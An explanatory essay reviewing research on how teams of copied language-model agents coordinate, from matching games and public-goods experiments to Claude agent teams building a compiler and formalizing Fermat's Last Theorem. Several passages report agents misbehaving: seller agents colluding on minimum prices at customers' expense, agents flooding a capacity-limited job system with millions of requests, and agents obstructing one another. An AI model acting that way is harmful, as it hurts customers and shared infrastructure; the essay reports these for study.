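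The agreement score is the chance that two players give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. It is about 1 if players spread their answers evenly, and 5 if everyone gives the same answer to a question with five options.

| Players | Amsterdam, picking freely | Amsterdam, trying to match | Nottingham, picking freely | Nottingham, trying to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
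| Llama models | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

People agreed only slightly more often than chance when they picked freely, but much more often when they tried to match. The models agreed fairly often when picking freely, and trying to match helped them much less. Most of the models' agreement seems to come from being alike rather than from thinking about a partner. This fits Ballestero and colleagues' finding that copies often match even when only different answers earn a reward.

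More similar models matched more often. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from different families, people were clearly better at matching in Nottingham. The Llama models on their own did better than people there, and the Qwen models did about as well as people. Even these groups mixed different versions, three of Llama and two of Qwen, so copies of a single version would probably agree even more often.

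The questions on which people did best show how a human forecaster could go wrong. One asked players to choose between Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Most people trying to match chose Florida, perhaps because it is a famous holiday destination. The models tended to choose whatever came first in the list, which doesn't work when the order changes. When encouraged to pick the option most unlike the others, they nearly always chose Ontario, the only one in Canada. They then matched each other about as often as people did, but a person paired with a model would still have failed to match.

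Another question offered five times of the week, and people chose Saturday night. The models split mainly between two answers until the researchers told them to answer as someone from Nottingham would, after which they scored 4.74 out of 5. The models evidently had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it without this hint. More reasoning didn't have the same effect. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then picked the first option in the shuffled list.

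### Ten guesses that must add up

Being alike is a disadvantage when players need to do different things. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) gave groups of agents a guessing game in which each agent names a whole number and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many agents are in the group. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

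Suppose ten exact copies are trying to make their guesses add up to a target of 63. If they all guess 6, the total of 60 is too low, and if they all then guess 7, the total of 70 is too high. They can go back and forth forever, because ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten. They could reach 63 if seven of them guessed 6 and three guessed 7, but an agent has no way to know which group it belongs to.

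Copies of GPT-4.1 could solve the game, partly because their answers vary from run to run. Riedl tested 7,150 groups of 3 to 15 copies, varying the randomness of the models' output. Raising the randomness from its lowest level to its highest increased the odds of success by about 50%. Each additional copy lowered the odds by about 8%, so the odds for a group of 15 were about 63% lower than for a group of 3. Larger human groups also find the game harder, though people can solve it reliably by taking on different roles.

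Riedl then tried to create such roles. In 200 groups of ten, the agents had only the rules. In another 200, each agent also had a persona, including a name, an occupation and a personality. In a third 200, the agents had personas and were also told to think about what the others might do. The personas made the agents' habits more distinct, and the instruction made them more distinct still, but the three kinds of group didn't differ significantly in how often they succeeded.

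Personas make copies different, but they don't determine who should guess high and who should guess low. Yuan and colleagues found a similar result with pairs of agents that had only the labels "Leader" and "Follower". Riedl did find some evidence that groups succeed more often when their members both pursue the same goal and complement one another. The instruction to think about others may help by encouraging this combination, but that effect fell just short of statistical significance.

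Thinking about the other agents also had drawbacks. Some agents running Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before answering, got stuck in endless loops trying to reconcile their own search for the number with feedback that depended on the others. A small Llama model mostly kept overshooting and undershooting instead.

### How far human experience carries over

Someone imagining thirty copies of herself draws on experience with people. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested whether groups of AI agents follow human patterns. Twelve models played classic economic games with their own copies, and Bin Tareaf compared the results with published human data.

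One of the games was a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs Hofstadter gave his friends, repeated for ten rounds. In human studies, average cooperation ranges from about 20% to 50%. Ten of the twelve models cooperated at least 73% of the time, and the other two cooperated 7% of the time or less. A forecast based on human players would therefore have been too low for ten models and too high for two.

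In another game, four players each received 20 points per round and decided how much to put into a common pool. Every point in the pool returned 0.4 points to each player, so contributing raised the group's total but lowered the contributor's own score. People typically start by contributing about half and end with about 15%. Eight of the eleven models with enough data also started near half, but by the tenth round none of the eleven matched the human figure. Seven were contributing more than at the start, three were contributing exactly the same amount, and Qwen3-32B had dropped from 15% to nothing.

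Part of the difference may arise because the models played with copies of themselves, while the people played with strangers. Many people give roughly what they expect others to give, so a few selfish members can lower contributions across the whole group. Copies of Qwen3-14B all gave exactly half in both the first and last rounds, so none gave the others a reason to cut back. This wouldn't explain why most models increased their contributions. Mixing different models in one group would better test the effect of similarity.

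Human groups also contribute more when members can pay to punish one another. Bin Tareaf could test this in nine models, and the option to punish reduced final contributions in four of them. Contributions tended to fall most in the models that spent the most on punishment, and didn't change in the two that never used it.

Human experience is a better guide to whether copies will agree on a name. In this game, 24 agents met in random pairs and tried to propose the same name from a list of ten, remembering only their last five meetings. Groups of people always settle on a name eventually, and ten of the twelve models did too. But the models reached agreement differently. For at least five of them, both agents in each of the first twenty pairs proposed the first name in the list.

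Bin Tareaf first concluded that the agents weren't negotiating at all, then shuffled the list separately for each agent. The five models still settled on a single name, but they took 75 to 129 meetings, compared with the 50 the test needs to detect any agreement. The models shared a preference for particular names, and seeing the list in the same order had made agreement even easier. A researcher who saw only the first result could easily have mistaken the effect of the list for an ability to cooperate.

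Some models reacted more strongly to trivial changes in the instructions than people probably would. When Bin Tareaf listed the two options of the prisoner's dilemma in the opposite order, Qwen3-14B's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1's by 40. It also isn't safe to assume that larger models generally behave more like people. The largest Qwen3 model came closest to human choices in a game where players try to ask for exactly one less than their partner, but it was also the model that contributed 15% and then nothing to the common pool.

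The models were open and small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the most capable systems may behave differently. The human data came mostly from Western university participants. Within those limits, human experience was a fairly good guide to how much the models would first put into the pool but a poor guide to what would happen afterwards, which is mostly what someone needs to know to forecast a month of work by a team of copies.

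### An instruction to look again

A small change in the instructions can also determine whether copies use one another's work. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a model short arithmetic tasks and a shared place to save notes, without telling them that it was shared or that other agents existed. Two of the copies each had half of the information for the same problem.

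Copies of GPT-6 Astra coordinated in 50 of 50 runs when the instructions included the words "check your workspace again before submitting", and in 1 of 50 runs without those words. Two researchers built the experiment separately and got the same results. A run counted as coordinated if one agent read a note another had written, whether or not it meant to cooperate.

The agents that needed each other's results all checked the notes once at the start, when they were empty. With the extra sentence, nearly all of them checked again after their partner had written something. Without it, none did, and in many runs the partner wrote nothing either. Someone imagining herself doing the task might assume she would check the notes before submitting an answer, and so expect the sentence to make little difference.

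## Teams of Claude agents on shared projects

The games in those experiments were short, and in many of them the copies couldn't talk. On a longer project, copies can write to one another, read one another's work and change their plans. In August 2026, Anthropic published several experiments of this kind with copies of its own models. Teams of Claude agents have also completed two larger projects, Carlini's compiler and a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Both succeeded only after someone changed how the agents divided the work.

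### Forty-five agents looking for flaws

In one experiment, Anthropic gave 45 copies of a model identical instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they all shared a forum where they could plan and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each finding was valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents, each assigned to a particular part of the code.

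With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. That is roughly 100,000 tokens per flaw for the team and 310,000 for the independent agents. But the team could search anywhere, and about half of its findings were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look. Within those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

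The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the forum helped. The team had more tokens, chose where to search and could talk, and any of these might explain the extra findings. The team also found 12 of the flaws that the independent agents found, which is more than half, so adding the rest would have raised the team's total only from 266 to 275. Anthropic nevertheless calls the two methods complementary because they had only those 12 flaws in common.

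The agents built their own tools and specialized in different kinds of flaw, although someone who imagined 45 copies of herself reading the same instructions might have expected them all to open the same program first. In this task, an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil anyone else's work. The team kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, so a forecaster could have extrapolated from the early results to the later ones, but not from one model to another, since 45 copies of Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

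Better evidence that communication itself can help comes from *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), in which a communicating team did as well on a set of unfamiliar puzzles as four times as many agents working independently. Independent agents may do better when computing power is limited or progress is hard to measure.

### Ten to eighty agents building a game

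When agents build one program together, each depends on what the others have done. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to make a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Agents proposed changes to the shared program, and the team had to merge them. Merge rates for the two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, fell steeply as teams grew. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 proposals and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they completed few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

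Three newer models merged most of their changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did this largely by staying out of one another's files, which Anthropic measured with a code-sharing score. If an agent wrote a share s of a file, other agents wrote 1 − s. The score averages 1 − s over all the agent's files, giving more weight to files in which the agent wrote a larger share:

code sharing = Σ s(1 − s) / Σ s

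An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1), or 0.18, so small repairs to another agent's file barely raise the score of an agent that otherwise works alone. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, had a relatively high score and still merged most of its changes.

Working in separate files is a sensible way to divide the work, and thirty copies of a human might well choose it, but it doesn't ensure that the files will fit together. All the games were bad, even when a team merged nearly everything: they didn't run at human speed, their interfaces were baffling and they were hard to learn. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste and thinks they need a lot of human direction for this kind of work, so we can learn little from the games about how much damage poor coordination did.

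Anthropic also tried three ways of organizing the teams, which made little difference to the results. Some agents were told only to form teams and work together, some were told which kinds of team to form, and some took assignments from an agent designated as CEO. A manager imagining copies of herself would probably have expected the CEO to help more, because a CEO, unlike a mere label such as "Leader", can divide up the work.

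### Thirty agents, one branch name

In the early game experiment, eighteen of thirty agents chose the same branch name. They failed at a splitting problem, because agents need different names to keep their work apart. They had the same model and the same instructions, so little could lead them to different answers.

A forum doesn't necessarily keep agents from duplicating one another's work. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each make something impressive, more than half built ray tracers, which draw images by calculating the paths of light, or compilers that can compile themselves. The agents could talk to one another, yet those with similar projects ran into similar failures. In a writers' workshop with no set subject, multiple agents in multiple runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". If all the agents read the forum before anyone has posted, each may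 conclude that its idea is still available.

Conformity does more damage when agents share a scarce resource. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. As in Hofstadter's lottery, sending more requests helps one participant only if the others don't do the same.

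In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, even though they could communicate, which sharply reduced their overall rewards. Their matching choices did not sustain the cooperation that Hofstadter hoped for between similar minds.

The same tendency helped the agents when they needed to match one another, though it hurt their customers. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods they all bought at the same wholesale price, and told each to maximize its own profit. Normally, each seller gains by undercutting the others, which drives prices down. With a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct communication, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

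People who imagine copies of themselves probably don't think about branch names. A decision that seems too small to simulate can still matter when thirty agents make it at once. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than these did, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. But agents facing the same situation should behave more alike than people would.

### Facts that only one agent knows

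Copies may also fail to tell one another what they need to know. Suppose four agents have to choose between two job applicants. All four know the same three points in favor of Alice, and each also knows a different point in favor of Bob. Each agent therefore sees Alice ahead by three points to one. If they pooled what they knew, Bob would win by four to three. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

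Anthropic ran 400 discussions per model in which groups of four agents chose between two options in areas such as hiring and property. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the facts that all four agents shared pointed to the wrong answer. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

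The agents had to recognize that their private information was important, and to take each other's seriously after a consensus had begun to form. Human groups have the same difficulty, even when nobody is hiding anything. This supports Rohin Shah's side of his exchange with Wei Dai about why large companies work badly, since the agents apparently had no conflicting interests to explain the loss. But the difference between Mythos 5 and the other models suggests that much of it can disappear as models improve.

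A person imagining four copies of herself would probably picture each one reading out its facts, which would make the answer obvious. She knows the puzzle contains hidden information, but her copies wouldn't. Each would see a fairly easy choice and three colleagues who agreed.

Telling agents to trust one another more would make them easier to mislead. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent relied on reports from four scripted scouts without knowing that one of them sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could detect the liar by noticing contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. An agent that believed every lone dissenter would do better on hidden-profile tasks but worse in this experiment.

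Copies with identical dispositions can also have different goals. When Anthropic gave three agents incompatible instructions for the same program, they generally obstructed one another before some of them negotiated a truce. Differing goals can also lead to worse results on ordinary errands. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found that groups of users got worse results when each had a separate agent than when one agent served them all.

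### Sixteen agents and one bug

Carlini's sixteen agents were less organized than the teams building games, with no leader and no forum. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file that named it. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the system that stored the shared code, forced the second to choose another. This solves a splitting problem even if all sixteen copies think alike and choose the same task, because the order in which their claims arrive separates them.

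After finishing a task, an agent merged the others' changes with its own, submitted the result and deleted its claim on the task, and a new session began. The changes often conflicted, but the agents could resolve the conflicts. Carlini also gave some agents permanent jobs, such as combining duplicate code, because language models often rewrite functions that already exist. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000.

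Claims of this kind don't always work. In a project at the coding company Cursor, agents held claims too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. Carlini's project had hundreds of failing tests, so an agent that lost one task could easily find another. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on compiling a different small program, such as the database SQLite.

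When the agents reached the Linux kernel, they all got stuck on the same bug. The system for claiming tasks was little help because they could see only one task. Carlini wrote a new test that used GCC, an established compiler that he knew worked. It compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files that Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the agent could compile some of those files with GCC to narrow down the search. By halving the number of suspect files each time, it could find one bad file among a thousand in about ten attempts.

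Different random selections led the agents to different bugs. If fifty files cause failures and each of sixteen agents finds one at random, together they will find about fourteen different files on average. The agents could remain identical because the test supplied the randomness. Some bugs appeared only when Claude's compiler compiled two particular files together, so the agents also had to search for pairs.

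Dividing the work by sixteen would have given a reasonable forecast while there were plenty of failing tests, but not once the agents reached the kernel. If a tenth of the job had been like the kernel before Carlini's fix, sixteen agents would have finished only 6.4 times as fast as one, since 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/16) = 6.4. A programmer imagining sixteen copies of herself would need to predict when they would run out of separate tasks, which depends more on the job and its tests than on what the copies are like.

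She might also have expected too little of them. Carlini himself hadn't expected this to be possible so early in 2026. The compiler can build Linux for three types of processor and compile the game Doom. The model mattered too, since the earlier Opus 4.5 had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

The compiler still had serious limitations. Even with all its optimizations turned on, it produced less efficient code than GCC did with none, and new features often broke old ones. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but didn't fully succeed. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. If so, adding more copies probably wouldn't have helped much.

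### How the Fermat agents lost their place

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalized Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, writing 13 million lines in the programming language Lean. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Wiles published the 129-page proof, the first correct one, in 1995. Formalizing it meant rewriting it so that a computer could check every step, including the ones that mathematicians skip as obvious.

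Several earlier attempts had failed. According to Anthropic's announcement of the proof, the agents had some early success but quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. They also duplicated work, according to DAPLab, a Columbia University group whose members helped build the system that replaced this approach. These attempts still contributed about 7% of the lines in the final proof, excluding boilerplate.

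*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the agents' new system, also called Prove2Me, which keeps a shared graph of what they have proved and what remains. Suppose statement A follows from B and C. An agent can submit a proof of A that assumes B and C, and the system then lists B and C as separate problems. Another agent can prove B without reading the proof of A. Once B and C are both proved, the system marks A as proved too. Nobody can edit a submitted statement, so the problem won't change while an agent is working on B.

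Agents could query the graph for statements that were ready to prove, which gave them the clear next step that Ought's relay players had sometimes lacked. The graph also stored descriptions in ordinary language, so agents could search for existing results.

Chen and colleagues explain that letting agents fill in gaps in the same set of files isn't enough, because the agents' edits interfere with one another and changing one result can force the computer to check many others again. Without an agreed list of intermediate goals, several agents may also formalize the same lemma in incompatible ways. They then fail at a splitting problem, because they chose the same lemma, and at a matching problem, because they wrote it differently.

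The Fermat team succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, but this wasn't a controlled test of the system. In one of Chen and colleagues' own projects, six agents wrote 151,000 lines. Another group had used 30,000 agent runs to produce slightly fewer lines for a different textbook. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the improvement came from Prove2Me and how much from newer models.

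### Copies checking copies

Lean rejects an incorrect proof, but an agent can still waste hours trying to prove a false statement. In the project described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents therefore usually checked statements before anyone worked on them. The paper describes several errors that these reviewers caught. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing that a particular case would work. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample.

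Identical reviewers may share blind spots, but these two used different methods and reached different conclusions. The published examples don't show how often this happened, since Claude chose most of them and Anthropic wanted to include notable moments. The final result doesn't depend on the agents' reviews, because two independent checking programs accepted the whole proof, and one also confirmed that it proved the intended theorem.

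The examples also include some poor forecasts by the agents. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish the argument for Mazur's theorem, a major step in the proof. They finished it that evening. Later, an agent took two hours and sixteen minutes to complete a step that another had expected to take weeks, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the difficult part. In both cases the agents overestimated how long the work would take, which is the reverse of the planning fallacy. They may have been estimating how long it would take a person.

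The agents could also be too optimistic. One estimated that a lemma would take days, but another noticed that the lemma depended on a theorem expected to take months.

A mathematician relying on her own experience would also have predicted a much slower project. Kevin Buzzard leads a formalization of the same theorem at Imperial College London, which is funded for five years and aims in that time only to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s. Even if thirty copies of his team could divide that work perfectly, they would need two months. The mathematician might also have overestimated how well the agents would organize themselves, since she would expect to remember what she had proved the day before.

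Even with Prove2Me, the agents repeated a great deal of work. Each proved its assigned statement separately and wrote whatever smaller results it needed. About two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and about a fifth of the lines are exact copies. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The graph prevented duplication only for the statements it tracked.

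### A thousand agents

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later run in which one lead agent and 999 helpers formalized the theorem again without Prove2Me. They used an ordinary shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. They took 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first team and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

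In the LEGO experiments, larger teams needed more labor for the same job, but this much larger team used fewer tokens. However, it had a newer model, and the researchers gave it a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline of the proof, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. A team of thirty with the same advantages might have used even fewer tokens.

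The run also doesn't prove that a leader is useful, even though this team had one and succeeded. The leader was told to split the problem and assign the parts, much like the CEO in the game experiment, where having a CEO made little difference. The proof had a list of milestones that a computer could check, while the game had no fixed list of parts and no test of whether it was fun.

Hardware limits were an earlier obstacle, unrelated to how the agents thought. When the researchers ran about 100 agents on one shared machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. They solved this by giving each of the 1,000 agents its own small virtual machine. A person who imagines a hundred copies of herself at work is unlikely to consider whether one computer could run them all.

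## Measuring what another identical agent adds

A team of 1,000 agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, but that figure doesn't show how much the last 900 agents contributed. To find out, researchers have to compare the results of a single agent and teams of different sizes.

### One agent with the team's budget

A single-agent baseline is the result of one agent given the same task, tools and budget as the team. The budget matters because teams usually use more tokens. If ten agents each write 10,000 tokens, the team has written 100,000. One agent with 100,000 tokens could try several approaches, check its answer and start again. If the team beats an agent that stopped after 10,000, the extra tokens may explain the whole improvement. Extra tokens are also one possible reason Anthropic's team of 45 agents found more security flaws than its independent agents did.

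Published comparisons often leave this problem open. In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026), teams built from the small models GPT-5.4 mini and nano averaged 89% on a set of navigation puzzles, while the stronger GPT-5.4 scored 10% alone. But GPT-5.4 had one attempt at each puzzle, and these puzzles are easier to solve by working through the constraints step by step. The smaller models may have done better because they could take several steps rather than because they had teammates.

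*It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) argues that single math questions and short coding tasks can't show whether a team's structure helps, because agents can solve them without coordinating. It cites research in which a simple majority vote accounts for most of the gains others had credited to debate between agents.

Matching budgets isn't always the right comparison. Someone who needs a program by Friday may pay for thirty agents to save a week, even if one agent could produce the same program for a tenth of the price. To answer the question about thirty copies, a forecaster needs to know both how long the team takes and how much work it uses. In the LEGO experiments, for example, teams of four finished sooner than pairs but used more labor.

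### Thirty agents, three opinions

Copies may add little if they keep making the same mistakes, even with an unlimited budget. Effective team size measures their contribution as the number of fully independent agents that would supply as much independent evidence as the actual team.

Suppose N agents each estimate the same number, such as how many hours a job will take. Each estimate has variance σ², which measures how widely it tends to miss. Any two agents' errors have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The variance of the team's average combines N variances with N(N − 1) covariances of rσ² each:

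Var(average) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²] / N² = σ²[1 + (N − 1)r] / N

The average of M independent agents has variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective team size:

M = N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

With 30 agents and a correlation of 0.3, M is 30/9.7, or about 3.1. As N grows, M approaches 1/r, so agents with that correlation can't count for more than about 3.3 independent agents, however many there are.

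| Agents | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.10 |
| 30 | 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.11 |

Copies' errors can be correlated even if the copies never communicate, because a question that is hard for one copy is usually hard for the rest. For the reviewers who all miss the same 5% of a program's bugs and each miss another 5% independently, the correlation between two reviewers' misses is about 0.47. Thirty such reviewers therefore have an effective size of 2.0.

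The formula applies to averages, and it can overstate the value of a team that does something other than averaging. Far more bugs would get past all thirty of those reviewers than would get past two independent reviewers. The formula also measures evidence rather than labor, so it doesn't count the work done when thirty copies with similar opinions write thirty different modules.

### What the exponent means

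The calculation assumes that correlation stays the same as the team grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, let it change. Their law takes its name from Maximilien Ringelmann, who reported in 1913 that people working together each contribute less as the group gets larger. They assume that correlation in a team of N agents is cN^(−β), where c and β are constants to be estimated. Substituting this for r and dividing by N gives the share of the team that counts as independent:

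R(N) = 1 / [1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β)]

The exponent β describes how quickly correlation falls as agents join. If β is 0, correlation never falls, and the effective team size levels off at 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, effective size keeps growing, but more and more slowly, roughly as N^β/c. With β at 0.25, a large team needs sixteen times as many agents to double its effective size. Effective size grows in proportion to the number of agents only when β is 1 or more.

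Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams of up to thirty agents on hard multiple-choice questions and arithmetic word problems. They mainly used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is now old. Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice. In some teams, the agents debated by seeing their teammates' answers. In one control condition, each agent saw only its own previous answer, and in another, it saw answers to unrelated questions.

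On the word problems, thirty debating agents had an effective size of about 1.8, with β close to 0. Thirty agents in either control condition had an effective size of about 6, with β around 0.25. On the multiple-choice questions, the effective size of debating teams leveled off at about 1.2, and β was close to 0 in every condition.

These figures measure how varied the agents' final answers were, and variety isn't always useful. When Bertalanič and Fortuna looked instead at whether agents were right or wrong on the same questions, the advantage in β disappeared, because much of the extra variety consisted of different wrong answers. Agreement can also be a good sign, since copies that are nearly always right will nearly always agree. Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before answering, scored 87% alone on the multiple-choice questions, and five debating copies had an effective size of 1.02.

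Debate made no clear difference to accuracy. On the word problems, accuracy rose from about 10% to 26–28% whether the agents saw their teammates' answers or only their own. The improvement seems to have come from looking at the problem again, which one agent can do alone.

The model of debate also predicts that reading more teammates has the same effect as debating for more rounds. Suppose an agent that disagrees with the majority adopts the majority's answer with probability a each time it reads a teammate who holds it. After reading k such teammates in each of t rounds, it still disagrees with probability (1 − a)^(kt), so only the product of k and t matters. The prediction held fairly well when the product was large. Teams whose agents read two teammates per round for six rounds, or four per round for three, reached similar levels of agreement. The prediction held less well after a single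 round.

The most useful result for a forecaster is that data from small teams predicted the effective size of large ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted the law to teams of two, three and five agents, then used it to predict teams of seven to thirty, with an average error of 5.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, 5.8% for Ministral-8B and 11.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. For Ministral and Llama, assuming a constant correlation did almost as well, with errors of 6.6% and 14.1%, so the exponent isn't always necessary.

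Changing how copies communicated barely affected the limit on effective size, but mixing the three models raised it from about 1.2 to 1.9 on one set of multiple-choice questions and from 1.8 to 2.9 on the word problems. The limit was lower for copies of Qwen2.5-32B than for copies of the 7B version, because the larger model's copies gave more similar answers. None of these tasks required agents to divide up work, so the law better describes agents that all answer the same question, like a panel of advisers, than agents that split up a job, like a team of programmers.

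### Where teams gained and lost

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams of agents to a single agent on longer tasks, in which agents use tools and respond to what they find. They gave every design the same instructions, tools and maximum total number of steps, so each team member had fewer steps than an agent working alone.

The researchers tested four ways to organize a team. In an independent team, agents worked separately, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In a centralized team, a coordinator assigned work and checked it. In a decentralized team, every agent could talk to every other. A hybrid team had a coordinator and some direct conversation between agents. The models were three versions each of GPT-5 (nano, mini and full size), Gemini (2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro) and Claude Sonnet (3.7, 4 and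 4.5). With six sets of tasks, this made 260 combinations.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralized | about 55%, independent |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralized | about 21%, independent |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralized | about 56%, independent |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid | 44.4%, independent |
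| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid | 17.0%, independent |

In relative terms, the results ranged from a gain of 81% to a loss of 70% and averaged almost zero. On a sixth task, which involved working at a computer's command line, independent agents did slightly better than one agent and centralized teams did 19% worse.

The financial questions were easy to divide among agents. One agent could read the news about a merger while another read the company's filings and a third considered its operations. Crafting an item in Minecraft takes a few steps, each of which depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, although only the third job was necessary. Because the number of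 steps was fixed, the team had fewer left for the task itself.

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This pattern is likely because a strong agent leaves less room for improvement, but six kinds of task are too few to determine the threshold precisely. If the pattern holds, a team that helps with today's model may be a waste of money once a stronger model is available.

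They also fitted a formula to predict performance from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and measures of coordination. It explained 37% of the variation in scores for combinations left out of the fitting. A simpler formula using only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so the coordination measures added little.

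The formula was better at choosing a design than at predicting its score. It picked the best of the five designs for 87% of the held-out combinations, compared with 20% for a random guess. However, the researchers held out combinations of model and design rather than whole tasks, so the formula had already been fitted to other results from the same six sets. Its success is therefore weaker evidence than success on a new kind of work would be. The teams also had at most four agents, so the study provides limited evidence about teams of thirty.

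### A peak that may move

In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested teams of every size from one to eight agents. The agents were copies of one model with different personalities and areas of expertise. They spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and the first agent then wrote the final answer.

As the number of agents grew, the accuracy of the larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, tended to rise to a peak and then decline. The smaller versions, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, mostly got worse. Large teams reduced accuracy most on logic and algebra, and less on factual questions.

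Larger teams also produce longer conversations, and length alone could confuse a model. Li and colleagues therefore added neutral filler to make every conversation the same length. Qwen2.5-72B's score in abstract algebra still rose from 60.8% with two agents to 72.5% with four, then fell to 64.7% with eight.

Each of those percentages comes from 17 questions asked three times. The peak is therefore 37 correct answers out of 51, compared with 31 and 33 at the other two sizes, and the difference could easily be chance. The researchers also state the pattern only for teams that equaled or beat the single agent at two or more sizes, which favors teams with a peak. The decline of the smaller models is less open to this objection. The study gives a forecaster reason to expect that more agents will sometimes make the answer worse, but not that four will be the best number for another model or task.

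The single agents in that study had less computing power than the teams. Because each agent reads what all the others have said, a team's token use grows roughly with the square of its size. An eight-agent team that performs only as well as one agent has therefore used far more computing power.

### Six team designs and an outsider

How a team works may matter more than its size. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared six published team designs with a single agent, all running on the older model GPT-4.1. They used 3,302 questions from ten tests of reasoning, coding and following instructions, and repeated everything three times. They also ran each design once on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve searching the web, reading files and using other tools.

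| Design | Ten tests | Tokens, compared with one agent on the ten tests | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 76.7% | 1.0 | 37.6% |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 1.3 | 36.4% |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 4.3 | 38.2% |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 1.4 | 37.0% |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 0.4 | 46.7% |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 0.3 | 39.4% |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 0.5 | 35.8% |

On the ten tests, only EvoAgent, which revises its agents' instructions as it goes, beat the single agent, and it did so in all three runs. Nearly two thirds of its extra correct answers came from one test of reasoning puzzles, and it did worse than the single agent on competition mathematics.

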